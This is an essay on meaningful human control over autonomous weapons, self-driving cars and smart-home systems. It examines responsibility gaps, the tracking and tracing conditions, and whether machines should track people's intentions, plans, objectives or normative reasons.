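# Reasons, intentions and objectives in accounts of meaningful human control over autonomous systems

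## Responsibility gaps and the demand for meaningful human control

Meaningful human control over a system is control that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The demand for it arises from a worry about harms for which nobody seems responsible. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers now also apply it to self-driving cars and other civilian machines. According to one influential account, people have this control only if the system responds to human reasons. Philosophers who accept this condition disagree about what a reason is. Some mean a person's intentions or plans, while others mean facts that count in favour of acting.

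In 1999 Sony brought out AIBO, a robot dog that can learn words and new ways of walking. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait to improve its performance. It finds that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the apartment, and runs into a small child, injuring him. Sony's engineers did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, a case in which an autonomous system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

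### Machines that go on learning

People ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias traces this division to control. A person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternative actions based on them. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the device will do and so lets the operator decide what to do with it.

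Some accidents have always fallen outside this scheme. A technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, with a twenty-minute delay and a sandstorm in the way, may lose it in a hole through no fault of her own, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepts such exceptions but claims that learning machines create a large and growing class of them.

The argument is that programmers lose control as techniques change. In a conventional program, someone has written every statement, and anyone who can read the language can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers find out what it does by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, often continues while the machine is in use. Tests before delivery then cannot establish how the machine will behave a year later, and errors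 become a normal part of its operation because it learns by making them. In genetic programming, where software evolves other software, the designer does not write the program that runs.

A human supervisor cannot always compensate for the loss of control, because the machine sometimes has information that the supervisor lacks or works too fast for anyone to follow. Matthias adds that society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

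In one of his examples of how the excuse works, an adaptive lift that learns the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but that proof does not cover individual waits, and the manufacturer could neither have predicted nor prevented this one.

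The argument is convincing about the single event but less so about the decision to deploy the machine. A company that sells a lift it knows will sometimes malfunction takes a risk with other people's safety. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the company might be responsible for selling the lift if it did not advertise the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it may not be. If a person who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the resulting harm, many of Matthias's responsibility gaps disappear.

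### Who should stand trial

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers that possibility in war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system had reasons for the attack; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow considers who could be charged instead and rules out each candidate in turn.

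The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but a system can attack the wrong targets without any negligence on their part. They may have warned the buyers of this risk, in which case whoever deploys the system takes it on. More fundamentally, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not blamed for what their children do after leaving home.

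Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for those choices, even though the officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders a long-range artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the comparison with artillery might be close enough if a weapon's autonomy amounted only to unpredictability. But armies want autonomous weapons precisely because they are supposed to pick targets well, and a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs from a shell that misses.

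The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. For Sparrow, holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise and blame, and so of reward and punishment. Punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that would move other people to sympathy or, if the verdict proved wrong, to remorse. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to die in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of building them.

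Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander does not fully control him, yet he does not understand enough to be morally responsible. For the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons would likewise be outside their commander's full control without being morally responsible themselves. Sparrow thinks this is enough to condemn their use, because the rules of conduct in war (*jus in bello*) require that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards that as the least respect owed to an enemy, and he points out that nobody can prosecute war crimes without a defendant. An army could hold the commanding officer responsible whatever happens, but that would be unfair to the officer.

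How much this proves depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow leaves open what it means for a machine to choose, and he accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His concession about artillery also counts against Matthias's argument, which rests mostly on unpredictability. Several philosophers have since denied that responsibility gaps exist, and others define them differently. Sparrow and Matthias show that responsibility becomes doubtful as control weakens, but not that a gap must open whenever a machine acts without supervision. The debate therefore moved on to what kind of control people need to keep.

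### From the loop to meaningful control

Sparrow thought that having a person approve every use of force would solve the problem only in the short to medium term. Combat is speeding up, enemies will attack the radio links between weapon and operator, and once one state can do without the operator, others will have a strong incentive to follow. He also saw a difficulty even while an operator remains. A fighter pilot may decide to fire based on icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. If the computer has sorted them wrongly, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the decision.

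Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the law of weapons, gave the demand its name. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper that shares its main title with Sparrow's, examined British policy. The government had assured Parliament that weapon systems would always remain under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 described it as only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and judged that this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 objected that "human control" by itself excludes too little, since some human sets the parameters of every mission. It called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out minimum requirements:

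- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the likely effects of the attack.
- A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" mattered to the slogan's inventors. In their view, an individual attack may include several target objects, but human control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each call for a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. The qualification soon dropped out of use. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that some people took the shortened phrase to mean control over weapon systems, while others took it to mean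 control over their critical functions or over individual attacks. Diplomats have still not settled the matter. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

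Much of the early discussion described control in terms of a "loop". A person is in the loop if the system only recommends an action and she decides, or if she can pause or stop the system. Article 36 (2015), in a briefing for members of Parliament, insisted that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that the person pressing the button may lack the information she needs to judge whether the system's recommendation is correct. Without it, she cannot know when to intervene, so it is not appropriate to hold her responsible for intervening or failing to.

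A person in the loop can lack control for reasons other than missing information. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that she may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. Even with every means of intervening, she may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do. They also note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government simply decrees that an officer will answer for the weapon, courts may be unable to convict him, and a conviction might be unfair. This is the same problem as Sparrow's dilemma about the commander. A theory of control must therefore include the conditions that would make it fair to hold the officer responsible.

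### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosophy of free will for a theory of meaningful human control. They chose a compatibilist account, on which people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes like everything else in nature. Some philosophers instead tie responsibility to a special human power to escape causal influence, and they may have to conclude that nobody is responsible for any decision handed to a machine. Sceptics about free will hold nobody responsible for anything. A compatibilist can ask what sort of causal process preserves responsibility, and whether such a process could run through a machine.

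Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the account of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On this account, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the mechanism leading to the action, meaning the decision process that actually operates in her, responds to reasons and is her own.

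In Veluwenkamp's restatement, a mechanism responds to reasons in the required way if it leads the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and causes her to act on them in some. An agent can recognise a reason without acting on it. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to go out and help, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The mechanism does not react to the reason he recognises, and this counts towards excusing him. Potent drugs, brain lesions and direct manipulation of the brain can excuse on similar grounds.

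In this test, Fischer and Ravizza use hypothetical circumstances to find out how the actual mechanism is disposed to behave, much as one learns that a glass is fragile by considering what would happen if it fell. They do not require that the agent could have brought those circumstances about, though the use of hypotheticals can suggest otherwise.

Ownership is separate from responsiveness to reasons, since a brainwashed person may respond to reasons flexibly but through a mechanism that someone else has put in her. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. This means she believes, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, because she chose the method knowing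 it was random and cannot blame the coin for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to what they call a socio-technical system, which includes the device and the people, rules and infrastructure around it. If a commander acts through a drone, then the drone, its operators and their interfaces are all part of the mechanism that leads to the action, and one can ask whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it. Meaningful human control requires both responsiveness, which becomes the *tracking condition*, and ownership, which becomes the *tracing condition*.

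### Tracking the facts

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can fall short of knowledge. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While you are out of the room, rain interrupts the match and the BBC shows a recording of the previous year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off and conclude that he is the new champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge.

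Nozick's diagnosis uses two subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would be so if things were otherwise. For a person S and a proposition P, knowledge requires not only that P is true and that S believes it, but also that:

1. if P were not the case, S would not believe that P;
2. if P were the case, S would believe that P.

The Wimbledon belief fails the first. If Federer had lost, you would still have believed that he won, because you were watching last year's match. The subjunctive form is essential. In elementary logic, an "if-then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if Federer did not win, you do not believe that he won" is true simply because he did win. The subjunctive version concerns whether your belief depends on the fact, and in this case it does not.

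The idea also applies to a machine, with the machine's output in place of the belief. For example, a military system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact when it would report children if there were any, and would not report them if there were none.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described in 2016. In their retelling, an algorithm learned from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, then sorted new pictures successfully. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, and the algorithm had learned to detect snow. Let P be "the animal in this picture is a wolf". If the picture shows a husky in the snow, P is false but the classifier still labels the animal a wolf, so the first conditional fails. If the classifier relies only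 on snow, it will label a wolf on green grass a husky, so the second conditional fails as well.

The case shows that a system can be accurate without tracking. As long as new pictures repeat the old pattern of backgrounds, the classifier can score perfectly, and the score won't reveal the fault. Tracking requires correct answers across many different situations, including ones that have not come up. No real system will be right in all of them, and the 2018 paper allows systems with probabilistic outputs. It leaves people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. That is sensible, but it means engineers can't determine from the tracking condition alone when to stop testing.

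### The double relation

The tracking condition requires a system to respond both to the relevant facts in its surroundings and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. The system would register any morally relevant difference in the facts, and would behave differently if the human reasons were different. A classifier that never confused a wolf with a husky would not be under anyone's control by virtue of its accuracy alone. It also matters whether a machine that has spotted a wolf photographs it, scares it off or shoots it, and whether this would change if the people behind the machine had reason to want something else.

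Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven return to the target where children may be present, but now suppose that the people there are young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be a legitimate target. The human reasons are now different, and the system should change its behaviour accordingly. In this example, however, the reasons change because a fact about who is at the target changes. A purer case of the second relation would keep the scene the same and change only the reasons of the people in command, for instance if they decided to spare a lawful target to protect a ceasefire. A weapon that registered every fact correctly but still fired would fail to track their reasons.

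Since the condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, engineers can satisfy it without making the device more intelligent. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives it a separate lane without cyclists. The reasons a system must respond to also depend on its task. A car has to respond to traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but it doesn't need to follow the laws of armed conflict.

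### Tracing an outcome to a person

Tracking alone does not ensure that anyone is responsible, because a system might respond to human reasons even if nobody understands it or regards its actions as their own. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may justly blame her for those effects.

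Philosophers already used tracing for cases that involve one person at two different moments. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his first drinks that evening, when he knew he would be driving. With complex machines, responsibility can trace from one person to another. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He cannot check everything, so he depends on engineers and inspectors, and responsibility may trace back to them if they failed to do their part.

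The same person must understand both what a weapon can do and that they are responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one has all of the required understanding, so a responsibility gap opens even though nobody meant any harm. The remedy in such a case is training and a clear division of duties, which better sensors would not replace.

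The same condition leads the two authors to a middle position on the claim, made by some critics of autonomous weapons, that a human must decide shortly before each attack. They think a human can have control from a distance and ahead of time, so an earlier decision to deploy a weapon might be enough. But they reject the view that existing targeting procedures already guarantee control, because a rule requiring a general to understand an autonomous weapon does not ensure that he does.

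### Whose reasons, and what kind

The 2018 definition leaves open whose reasons a system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that they must be human reasons, and those of a designer or a legislator may count, not just those of the person at the controls. They leave the question open deliberately because they hold that the relevant people differ from one setting to another.

The other is what counts as a reason, and their examples suggest different answers. In one, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the tracking condition as satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and infer that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. "Reasons" in this example are whatever moved the commander. But the condition refers to the moral reasons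 *relevant in the circumstances*, which suggests reasons that ought to have moved her, whether or not they did.

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. On the dominant view it is a fact, such as the fact that your grandmother is ill, which is a reason to visit her. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which a person acts. On Donald Davidson's influential account it is a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire, that together cause the action and make sense of it.

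Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons with the case of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work. She believes that it is going to rain and wants to stay dry, so she has a motivating reason to take it. If the sky stays clear, she has no normative reason to take it and, if anything, has one to leave it at home. Her mistake here is about the weather, but she could also misjudge whether a fact counts in favour of an action. When she makes neither mistake, the two kinds of reason match, because she correctly believes that it will rain and acts on that fact.

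Whether a machine tracks motivating or normative reasons affects what it does. A household robot that tracked Alida's motivating reason would pack her umbrella on a dry day, because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A robot that tracked her normative reasons, and had a better forecast than she did, would leave the umbrella at home. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires tracking normative reasons, against other writers who define the tracking condition in terms of people's intentions and plans.

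## How intentions, objectives, programmes and strategies differ

Writers who want machines to track people's intentions and plans tend to use the word "reason" broadly. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, apply it to "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior", and give intentions and plans as examples. They discuss lorries that travel in a close convoy, with the lead driver setting the route. In their example, John leads a convoy from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He plans to skip the signposted exit because he has had bad experiences with it, but he tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. This fear motivates and explains his silence, so it counts as a reason under the broad definition, but it is hard to see why a lorry should respond to it.

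The definition also obscures the difference between John's plan and his aim. Calvert and colleagues divide reasons into proximal ones, such as the intention to steer or brake, and distal ones, which they call plans. They count both John's plan to skip the exit and the aim of delivering the cargo on time as distal. In the story, the plan conflicts with the aim. Some of the following drivers grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit, while the rest of the convoy follows John, gets stuck in a provincial town and arrives late. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the convoy tracked John's reasons, because it went where he meant it to go. But his job was to deliver the cargo on time, and the convoy failed to do that because it followed his plan.

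*Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) takes the same approach to household devices. Umbrello describes a reason in a footnote as "any element that can both prompt and demonstrate human behavior", and gives "objectives, programs and strategies" as examples without defining them. The main text on the same page describes reasons as intentions, plans and objectives, so only objectives appear in both lists.

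Umbrello uses climate control as an example. An ordinary heating system keeps the same temperature setting until somebody changes it. Umbrello wants an automated system to follow people's reasons as far as the technology allows, not just their latest command. If it turns up the heat whenever someone asks, it may sacrifice the household's general aim of using energy efficiently, or break a law on saving energy. Umbrello lists reducing energy consumption as a plan, under a heading that describes plans as general objectives, and elsewhere calls plans overarching intentions.

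A thermostat's behaviour would depend on whether it was designed to follow an intention, an objective, a programme or a strategy. Suppose a household wants to use less energy. Its strategy is to heat only the rooms people are using, and it has a timer that turns everything off at ten. If somebody is still working in the study at half past ten, a thermostat that follows the timer lets the room go cold, while one that follows the strategy keeps it warm. Veluwenkamp denies that any of these four is, strictly speaking, a reason, but points out that a person's intentions may not match her goals, so designers need to know which to build for.

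### Three uses of "intention"

Philosophers have given "intention" more attention than any other word on these lists. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives an example of each. An author may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type words intentionally, and type them with the further intention of writing an opening sentence. Anscombe did not think the word was ambiguous. She took the temptation to speak of different senses as evidence that people understand the concept poorly.

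Even if there is only one concept of intention, its three uses place different demands on a machine. A driver who says "I'm going to take the next exit" has announced a future action, and the car still has time to check whether the exit is clear. If she is already turning the wheel, the car has to respond to an intentional action. If asked with what intention she is turning it, she may answer "to get home", which is a goal well beyond the turn itself. An engineer asked to make the car track the driver's intention would need to know which of these is meant.

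In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from intentions about the future, whereas Anscombe had treated intentional action as the basic case. Bratman argues that people are planning creatures who settle in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. The decision then guides their later conduct and helps them coordinate with each other. Ordinary beliefs and desires do not play this role, so Bratman rejects the view that an intention is simply a combination of the two. Intentions therefore differ from motivating reasons as Davidson described them.

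Intentions typically belong to larger plans. Bratman notes that "plan" can mean a state of mind or an abstract structure, such as a set of rules that pairs circumstances with actions. He uses it for the state of mind, while engineers are more likely to mean the abstract structure. A route in a navigation system is a plan in the engineers' sense, and it stays in the system's memory after the driver has given up the journey.

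Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list control, stability, consistency and means-end coherence as the features that let intentions serve their function. An intention governs what a person does, and she does not keep reconsidering it. Her intentions have to fit together, and she has to settle on means to what she intends. Bratman's 1984 argument relies mostly on consistency. His requirement, which he calls strong consistency, is that a rational person be able, other things being equal, to combine all her intentions into one plan that she could carry out if her beliefs were true. Desires do not have to meet this requirement. Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

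*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view, which it describes as overwhelmingly predominant, that an intention is a state of mind like a plan. It holds instead that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or performing a failed version of it, and that no mental state is common to both cases. If this is correct, there is no intention behind a driver's actions for a machine to detect, at least while she is acting.

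### Aiming at two targets

Bratman's best-known example shows that a person can try to bring something about without intending it. A man plays a video game in which he guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled and hits the target. He has hit it intentionally. Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still seems to have hit target 1 intentionally.

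In the last version, the two games are linked. If the player is about to hit both targets at once, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. He knows this, but hitting either one earns a reward, and he decides to play both games because the better chance of a hit outweighs the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1.

According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. On this view, the player must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew he could not hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational to have them. Since his way of playing was reasonable, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, even though he hit target 1 intentionally.

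A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, rather than target 1 in particular, and that he could consistently intend this. Bratman compares him with someone who has one gun and only enough skill to aim at a pair of targets close together. If she hits target 1, she has intentionally hit one of the two but has not intentionally hit target 1. The player differs because he guides his attempt at each target separately. He adjusts one hand by watching target 1, and ends that attempt when he sees that he has hit that target.

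Another reply is that the reward gives the player good reason to have both intentions, even if they are inconsistent. Bratman answers that to pursue the reward he only has to *try* to hit each target. Some philosophers still take cases like this to show that a rational person can intend two ends she knows are incompatible. Bratman's answer seems better, because an intention to hit target 1 would normally make the player drop anything that interfered with hitting it, but he keeps aiming at target 2. It is less clear what he does intend. Bratman suggests that he may intend to try for each target, to hit each if he can, or just to hit one of them.

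Hitting each target is nevertheless an objective of his, in the ordinary sense of a result that he wants and is working towards. These objectives conflict, but he can pursue both without being irrational. A device that helps him aim would therefore have to treat the two hits as objectives and steady both of his hands. If it treated them as intentions, it would classify them as inconsistent and might make him choose between them.

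The device could not learn which to do by watching him play. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and Bratman acknowledges that this seems even more clearly true of intending. But the player tries to hit both targets without intending to hit either. The difference lies in how his attitude to one target restricts his other plans, which is hard to observe from outside.

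A person may also know that her actions will involve something without intending it. Bratman imagines a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that it will wear down his shoes. He doesn't intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he gives no thought to how to do it. If he intended to be at the track by nine, he would work out how to get there. Similarly, a basketball player who intends a jump shot knows that he has to stop on his left foot, but he need not intend that as well, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. A driver who means to take an exit does not normally form a separate intention for each movement of the wheel, so a self-driving car will do many things for which there is no matching intention.

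### Objectives, strategies, programmes and norms

Bratman's account covers intentions and plans. The other terms on Umbrello's list have no author's definition to rely on, so the definitions of objective, strategy and programme given here are reconstructed from ordinary usage.

- An *intention* is a commitment to do something, now or later, that guides conduct and resists reconsideration. This condenses Bratman's account, including his later work.
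- A *plan* is a partly filled-in structure of intentions that coordinates a person's actions over time. This too follows Bratman.
- An *objective* is a result that a person wants to bring about, whatever the means (reconstructed).
- A *strategy* is a general way of reaching an objective that leaves the single steps open (reconstructed).
- A *programme* is a sequence of steps that someone has fixed in advance (reconstructed).

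A strategy is like a plan with most of its steps missing, except that a person can favour a strategy without committing to it. A programme is closest to a plan in the abstract sense. Nobody has to have it in mind, so a heating timer keeps working after its owner forgets about it.

The labels also depend on the starting point. Using the motorway is a strategy for someone who wants to get home but an objective for someone looking for a slip road. Two people could therefore describe the same journey differently without either being wrong, and a designer would have to say which description the car should use.

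Umbrello has an example in which the choice is harder to notice. The digital assistant that runs Mary's household has bought three times as much broccoli as she usually buys. It may have done this because she had been buying broccoli more often, or because she had registered for a diet plan on her fitness app. Umbrello thinks the assistant's behaviour satisfies the tracking condition on either explanation, though he adds that this is not enough for meaningful human control. But if Mary gave up the diet, an assistant that followed the diet would stop ordering extra broccoli at once, while one that followed her past purchases would continue for a while.

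In work from the 1970s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that norms can be reasons for action, though they need not belong to any individual's state of mind. Like plans, norms coordinate people's narrower intentions and save them from considering every question afresh. Raz held that a person who follows a rule treats it both as a consideration on one side of a question and as a reason not to act on some of the considerations on the other side. He called the latter an exclusionary reason.

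When Mary tells her assistant to play music at full volume, it goes no higher than 40 per cent, because the law where she lives restricts noise after eleven at night. This norm applies however much she wants loud music, which fits Raz's description. Umbrello says the tracking condition can still be satisfied, since the assistant is responding to the reasons of the state and of the designers who programmed it to respect the law.

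That answer depends on treating the state as an agent with reasons of its own. If a reason must motivate the person concerned, a law Mary has never heard of cannot be one of her reasons. Raz avoids this difficulty because he takes reasons to be facts, and it may be a fact that a rule applies to Mary even if she does not know about it.

### The blocked exit

A car journey can show how the items on Umbrello's list differ from each other and from an intention. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to be home safely by seven. She prefers the motorway to country lanes, and she fixed a route before leaving. She now intends to take the next exit, as the route requires, but a lorry she has not seen is blocking it. The car could instead leave at the following junction and use country lanes, arriving at ten to seven, or stay on the motorway until a later junction and arrive at quarter past seven.

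| What the car tracks | In this example | What the car does | What change would make it act differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | She means to take the next exit | Turns into the exit and, at best, stops behind the lorry | She changes her mind about the exit |
| Programme | The route she fixed before leaving | Turns into the exit and, at best, stops behind the lorry | Someone enters a new route |
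| Strategy | Use the motorway and avoid country lanes | Drives past and stays on the motorway until the distant junction, arriving at 7.15 | She comes to prefer country lanes |
| Objective | To be home safely by seven | Drives past and uses the country lanes, arriving at 6.50 | She no longer wants to be home by seven |

The car that tracks her intention and the car that tracks her programme do the same thing here, so someone watching could not tell them apart. They would behave differently only if she changed her mind without changing the route.

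Bratman's consistency requirement is relative to a person's beliefs, and the passenger believes that the exit is clear, so her plan is not irrational. A car that checked only for conflicts among her intentions and beliefs would find none. To discover that her plan will fail, the car needs information about the road that she lacks.

She might intend to take the exit only if it is open. Bratman allows for conditional intentions of this kind and counts them as realised if the condition turns out to be false, so the car that drives past would not have gone against her intention. This reading is reasonable, and it makes tracking intentions look much less foolish. But she never stated the condition, and to infer that she would not want to turn off behind a stationary lorry, the car would have to use her reason for wanting the exit. It would then already be tracking her objective.

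Tracking the objective also has problems. "Home safely by seven" combines two results that can conflict. In fog, the car would have to decide how much danger to accept in order to arrive on time, and the objective does not specify this. The objective also does not rule out any means of achieving it. A car that tracked only this objective might use the hard shoulder if that were safe and quick, even though the law forbids it and the passenger would be appalled.

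### A tracking condition for each

Nozick's two conditionals can be adapted to each item in turn. The resulting pairs are again reconstructions.

A system tracks a person's **intentions** if, for any action detailed enough for her to form an intention about it but no more detailed than that:

1. if she did not intend the system to perform the action, it would not perform it;
2. if she intended the system to perform the action, it would perform it.

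It tracks a **programme** if, for any step:

1. if the programme did not include the step at this point, the system would not take it;
2. if the programme included the step at this point, the system would take it.

It tracks her **strategy** if, for any general way of proceeding:

1. if she did not favour it, the system would not limit itself to steps that fit it;
2. if she favoured it, the system would choose only steps that fit it.

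It tracks her **objective** if, for any result:

1. if she did not want the result, the system would not choose its steps in order to bring it about;
2. if she wanted the result, the system would choose steps that bring it about, as long as there were any.

The word "detailed" lets the condition for intentions accommodate Bratman's jump shot. Without that word, a car would violate the condition every time it made a small steering correction that the passenger had not thought about.

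A system can satisfy any one of these conditions and fail the other three. One clear departure is enough to fail a condition. If the passenger intends the car to do something and it does not, then it is false that the car would do what she intended. The following cases place the same passenger in different circumstances.

Suppose the car responds only to her intentions. She mistakes an earlier junction for her own and intends to turn off there, so the car turns, as it would for any such intention. The turn is not on her route, takes her onto the country lanes she wanted to avoid, and makes her late.

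In this case, the car follows only the programme. When she fixed the route, roadworks had closed part of the motorway, so the route includes a long detour through the lanes. The motorway has since reopened. She now intends to stay on it, which would get her home in time, but the car takes the detour.

This time the exit is clear, and she intends to take it. A car that tracks only her strategy has no basis for choosing between this exit and the distant junction, because both would keep her off the lanes. If it happens to choose the distant junction, it goes against her intention and her route and gets her home at a quarter past seven.

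At the blocked exit, the car met only her objective. It drove past the exit she meant to take, abandoned the route, used the lanes she dislikes and got her home by ten to seven.

Requiring the car to track everything, so that the designer need not choose, works only when the passenger's reasons agree. Calvert and colleagues come close to this requirement when they recommend that each part of a system respond to as many of the relevant reasons as possible. At the blocked exit the reasons conflict, because no car can wait behind the lorry as the route requires and also have the passenger home by seven. If "reasons" covers both the route and the objective, the car will fail to respond to one of her reasons whatever it does.

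## The view that systems should track intentions and plans

A car that responds to everything its passenger wants needs a way to choose between her reasons when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. An intention to brake is among the closest, and the values of a whole society are among the most distant. Like Calvert and colleagues and Umbrello, they count intentions, plans and norms as reasons.

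Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have good reasons to start with intentions and plans, one of which is that these explain what people do. A driver's intention to leave the motorway, for example, explains why her car turned right, whereas the motor and steering column explain only how it turned. They take this idea from Anscombe and extend it from human action to systems made up of people and machines. If nobody's intentions or plans explain why a car did what it did, it is hard to believe that anyone was in control of it.

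Intentions also belong to particular people. Roadworks ahead may be a reason to turn off the road without being anyone's in particular, but the intention to turn off belongs to the driver. Meaningful human control is meant to keep people responsible, so it helps if every reason belongs to someone. One can then ask whose reasons a system responds to, and to what extent.

The last argument for this view is practical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required a system to track the "relevant" reasons but did not specify which reasons are relevant. An engineer who has to decide this alone may do so arbitrarily. She can work with intentions, because a foot on the brake or a destination typed into the navigation system is evidence of what the driver wants. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, so a designer can compare two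 cars even if neither fully meets them.

### Michon's three levels of driving

The traffic psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into three levels in 1985. At the *strategic* level, the driver plans the trip, including the destination and route. At the *tactical* level, she carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking. At the *operational* level, she steers, brakes and accelerates. The higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones. For example, a driver who has decided to overtake has to steer out, speed up and steer back in.

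Michon's levels describe what drivers do, and their relation to control in general is not obvious. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use them to define control, holding that a vehicle is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations.

They object that this definition is too weak. Because of the "or", a man who enters his address and falls asleep is in control as long as the car heads for his house. He may not understand how the car gets there, and it may do things on the way that he would never have agreed to. The definition also treats machines the same as people. Software is in operational control of a car whenever the car follows the software's commands. An investigator could therefore find that something controlled the car at every level and still have nobody to hold responsible for a crash.

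The complaint about the sleeping man needs qualifying, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that people often have a plan without detailed intentions about how to carry it out. A train passenger plans to be in town by nine but has no view about the train's speed or route. She has no more influence over these details than the man asleep in his car. If the train is under better human control, that must be because of other people, such as the driver, the signallers and whoever wrote the railway's rules.

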